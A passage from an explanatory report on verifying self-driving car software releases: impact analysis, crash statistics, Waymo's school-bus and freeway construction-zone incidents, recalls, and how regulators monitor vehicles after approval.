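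Findings about procedures last longest. TÜV SÜD's audits of Waymo could remain accurate after ten software releases, as long as staff still follow the same policies. A single update can make findings about stated reasons out of date. In the KAIST team's test, negating the text of the stated reasons affected Alpamayo-1.5's path far more than its predecessor's, so a company that publishes explanations would have to repeat those tests for each new model.

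### Deciding what to recheck

Repeating every test after every release would take too long, so engineers use change impact analysis to choose:

1. List everything that changed, including hardware, maps, the ODD and instructions to staff.
2. Find the safety-case claims that depend on a changed part, directly or through another part.
3. Rerun the tests behind those claims, plus a broad set of older tests in case the tracing missed something.
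4. Put the release on a few cars first and watch how they drive.

For the street with the parked van, the analysis might look like this:

| Change | Claim that depends on it | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Brake pads from a new supplier | The car brakes at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road | Brake tests, wet and dry |
| Retrained pedestrian detector | The car starts braking within 0.5 seconds | All 200 track runs, especially the slowest |
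| Service after dark | The pedestrian comes into view at least 10 metres ahead | Sight lines and response times at night |
| New script for remote staff | Staff answer the car's questions correctly | A sample of recorded requests and answers |

The second step is the hardest because the dependence can be indirect. An unchanged planner may behave differently because it receives different predictions. With an end-to-end network, tracing hardly narrows the list. Retraining can alter every weight, so every claim about how the network drives needs new evidence, although the brake tests remain valid.

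Reviewers should compare the two versions case by case. Suppose engineers replay 10,000 recorded scenes, and the new release handles 40 scenes that the old one failed but fails 30 that the old one handled. The total score rises by ten even though the release has 30 new failures, any of which could involve a child in the road.

In the last step, the company might install the release on 5% of its cars and compare them with the rest on the same streets in the same weeks. Hard braking, traffic violations and requests for remote help happen often enough to reveal a problem quickly, but serious crashes are too rare to do so.

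### How little one release can prove

Suppose a release drives 5 million miles before the company replaces it, and the human benchmark is 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. If the release is as dangerous as human drivers, it will have one serious crash on average. By the Poisson formula given earlier, the chance that it has none is e^(−1), or 37%. For a release twice as dangerous, the chance is still 14%. A record with no serious crashes is therefore weak evidence that a release is safer than human drivers.

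Less severe crashes provide more information. At the rates on Waymo's hub, human drivers would have about eight airbag crashes in 5 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have one or two. If a release had only two, that would be good evidence that it was safer than human drivers but poor evidence that it was as safe as earlier releases, because a release with twice Waymo's usual rate would still have two or fewer 43% of the time.

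Companies avoid the problem of small numbers by pooling data from all their releases, but a pooled total can hide a bad release. Suppose human drivers have 0.2 serious crashes per million miles. If 19 releases each drive 5 million miles at a rate of 0.02, and the twentieth drives the same distance at 0.4, the fleet will average 3.9 serious crashes in 100 million miles, about 80% fewer than human drivers. But the twentieth release, which is the one now on the road, has serious crashes at twice the human rate.

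There is still a good case for pooling, because successive releases share most of their design and few will drive far enough to be judged alone. Pooling also prevents cherry-picking. If all 20 releases were as dangerous as human drivers, about seven would have clean records by luck, and the company could advertise any of them. The pooled rate is fair evidence of whether the company's service has been safer than human driving so far, but much weaker evidence of whether this month's software is safer.

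One compromise is to count old miles at a discount w, between 0 and 1:

rate = (w · old crashes + new crashes) / (w · old miles + new miles)

With two crashes in 95 million old miles and two in 5 million new ones, the crash rate per million miles is 0.04 if the old data count fully, 0.15 if they count for a tenth, and 0.40 if they don't count at all. Because the weight given to old data, w, affects the rate so much, the analyst should set it before seeing the crashes, based on how much the software changed. Readers could do this calculation if Waymo published miles and crashes for each software release.

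### The school-bus violations

In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta pulled out of a side street, crossed in front of a stopped school bus near students getting off, then turned left around it. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. Its opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), cites media reports as the reason for the inquiry.

Waymo had by then noticed a rise in such events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, explains the cause. Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August, in wide use from mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and moved it on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

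Indirect dependence like this makes impact analysis difficult. An engineer who retested only the changed prediction software could have found that its predictions had improved on average. Replaying recordings of earlier stops for school buses would have been more likely to expose the fault.

The first event that Waymo linked to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to fix the fault before the next scheduled release, and Waymo updated the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions from the fault.

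The Austin school district said in a letter of 20 November, cited in the AI Incident Database, that five incidents had happened that month after Waymo claimed to have updated the software. In one, a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused.

Waymo announced a recall on 5 December and filed it five days later. Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that the company was proud of its safety record, but that "our behavior should be better". Every affected car had already received the fix by 17 November, so the recall installed nothing new, and comparing violations before and after the December recall uses the wrong date.

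More violations followed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026. The NTSB began its own investigation that month.

One of those incidents, on 12 January, had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. TÜV SÜD had found that Waymo's remote-assistance practices followed industry guidance, but following it does not prevent every wrong answer.

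Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. That supports Waymo's view that its cars should be compared with people. Waymo's safety board had looked at how often people commit this offence before deciding on the recall. Pickford, of the district's police, replied in the Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". One fix should in principle correct the whole fleet, so it is reasonable to expect a repeated error to disappear faster than it would among thousands of separate drivers.

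On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). NHTSA says that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete, and that it wants to find out what caused them. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). That is encouraging, but this period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without anybody issuing a citation.

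### How an outsider could have verified the fix

Waymo's recall report supports the narrow claim that the software no longer makes a car drive on to get out of a bus's way. This is easy to confuse with the broader claim parents care about, that the cars stop for school buses and stay stopped. The 12 January incident disproves the broader claim, but the narrow one could still be true.

A count of violations can't settle either claim without the number of times the cars met a stopped bus. Suppose there were 12 violations in 10,000 encounters before the fix and 12 in 50,000 after it. Half of the violations came after the fix, yet the rate fell by 80%. NHTSA's finding has the same limitation. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, but nearly a year passed between the fix and the recall query, so most incidents could fall in the longer period even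 if the rate had dropped sharply. The finding does show that violations continued, so the fix had not solved the whole problem.

The regulator asked for most of what a proper check requires. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, demands:

- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus
- the exact software version in each incident, and the versions before and after every relevant change
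- video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, including any remote assistance
- the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, shown alongside the video
- every test or analysis of the problem, finished or not

The version numbers would show whether the district's five November incidents involved cars that had not yet received the fix. The video and planned paths would let a reviewer distinguish software faults from wrong answers by remote staff.

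With these records, an independent tester could replay each incident. The old software should make the car move off too early, since a replay that doesn't reproduce the fault can't show that the fix removed it. The new software should keep the car still. Recorded images suit this test well because they remain accurate until the recorded car drives away, and the test is about the decision to drive away.

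The tester should also stage new cases with a real bus on a closed road, using a car picked from the fleet. They should vary the direction from which the car approaches and have other vehicles pass the bus first, as happened on 12 January. Even after 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be almost 1%, and at that rate a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week would pass almost ten of them. Staged tests can therefore expose a bad fix more easily than they can confirm a good one, so someone also has to keep counting how often the cars pass stopped buses on public roads.

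According to Education Week (2026), cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations, so this evidence did not come from Waymo. The district could also have counted the Waymos that stopped correctly, which would have provided a violation rate that didn't depend on the company's figures.

Parents may still have to rely on the regulator's conclusion. NHTSA's public copy of Waymo's reply to a separate inquiry is blank after several requests, including one for documents about each incident.

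### The freeway record

The software had changed in the school bus cases, but on freeways the more important change was probably where the cars drove. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reports that freeway service began in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025.

In early April 2026, Waymo cars began driving past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026). Waymo identified six such incidents, then another seven in the Bay Area in May. It stopped using freeways and in June recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones* reports that the recall covers systems made since May 2022, long before the public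 service began, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy on 13 June. No single release seems to have introduced the fault.

A car that recognises cones on a city street may still miss a sign that closes a freeway ramp, so a good record in the city could not have ruled out this problem. When a company adds freeways to its operational design domain (ODD), it should treat every claim about signs, closures and stopping distances as untested at the new speeds.

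Waymo's cars returned to freeways at the end of July with an update that changed how they recognise scenes and choose routes, according to KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). On 5 November, three of them drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Highway 280.

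California's DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways from 11 November. In Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), a DMV spokesperson cites an "imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into active work zones. The restriction will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the November incidents came after earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

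Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It also paused freeway driving in its other markets to "evaluate our performance" and said it was working with state officials to resume. Waymo had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

The July update may have helped a good deal. The spring incidents came about twice a week, so even if the update had prevented 95% of them, one or two would still have been likely in the 14 weeks before 5 November, assuming similar mileage. But the DMV didn't need to show that the update had failed completely. A car at freeway speed among people on foot can kill several of them, so waiting for an injury would have been a poor test. The restriction was also narrow, since it didn't affect Waymo's service on ordinary streets.

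The three cars near Burlingame show another limit of the crash statistics. The Poisson calculations assume that crashes are independent, but cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure within minutes. A fleet with such a fault could go months without a serious crash and then have several in one night.

To get the restriction lifted, Waymo could report how many of the planned closures on road authorities' lists its cars approached, how many they avoided and which software version each car was running. An auditor could check a sample against the cars' location logs. Unannounced closures would need separate tests, because an update that improves routing from a list won't help with them.

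### Monitoring after approval

The school-bus and freeway incidents that led to these recalls involved no collisions, so the federal crash-reporting order did not require Waymo to report them as crashes. A monitoring system therefore has to detect warning signs before a collision occurs.

In countries that approve vehicles before sale, the UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to monitor their systems. The rules build on guidelines that the same UN forum endorsed in 2024, which provide for prompt reports to the authorities about safety-critical events and periodic reports about how the system performs in service. The periodic reports matter because a single odd stop may look harmless, while a few hundred of them may show a problem.

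A serious event or a worrying pattern can lead the authority to investigate and require a remedy. Under the 1958 treaty, a country that finds that approved vehicles don't meet the rules notifies the authority that approved them. That authority must get the fault corrected, and the country can stop sales of those vehicles until then. The authority can also withdraw its approval.

UN Regulation No. 156, from 2020, covers software updates. It requires the manufacturer to record software versions and to assess, before each update, whether the change affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority. This makes impact analysis a legal duty, but the manufacturer still does the first assessment. It might reasonably classify a better way of predicting traffic as a minor improvement and miss the effect on school buses as Waymo did.

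American regulators have no such approval to extend or withdraw, but a state can restrict a permit. California DMV's 2026 rules also let officials close an area to self-driving cars during an emergency. Cars already inside must leave, and a company whose cars break the rule can lose part or all of its permit. The penalty doesn't require a crash, and police at the scene can see whether a car has entered.
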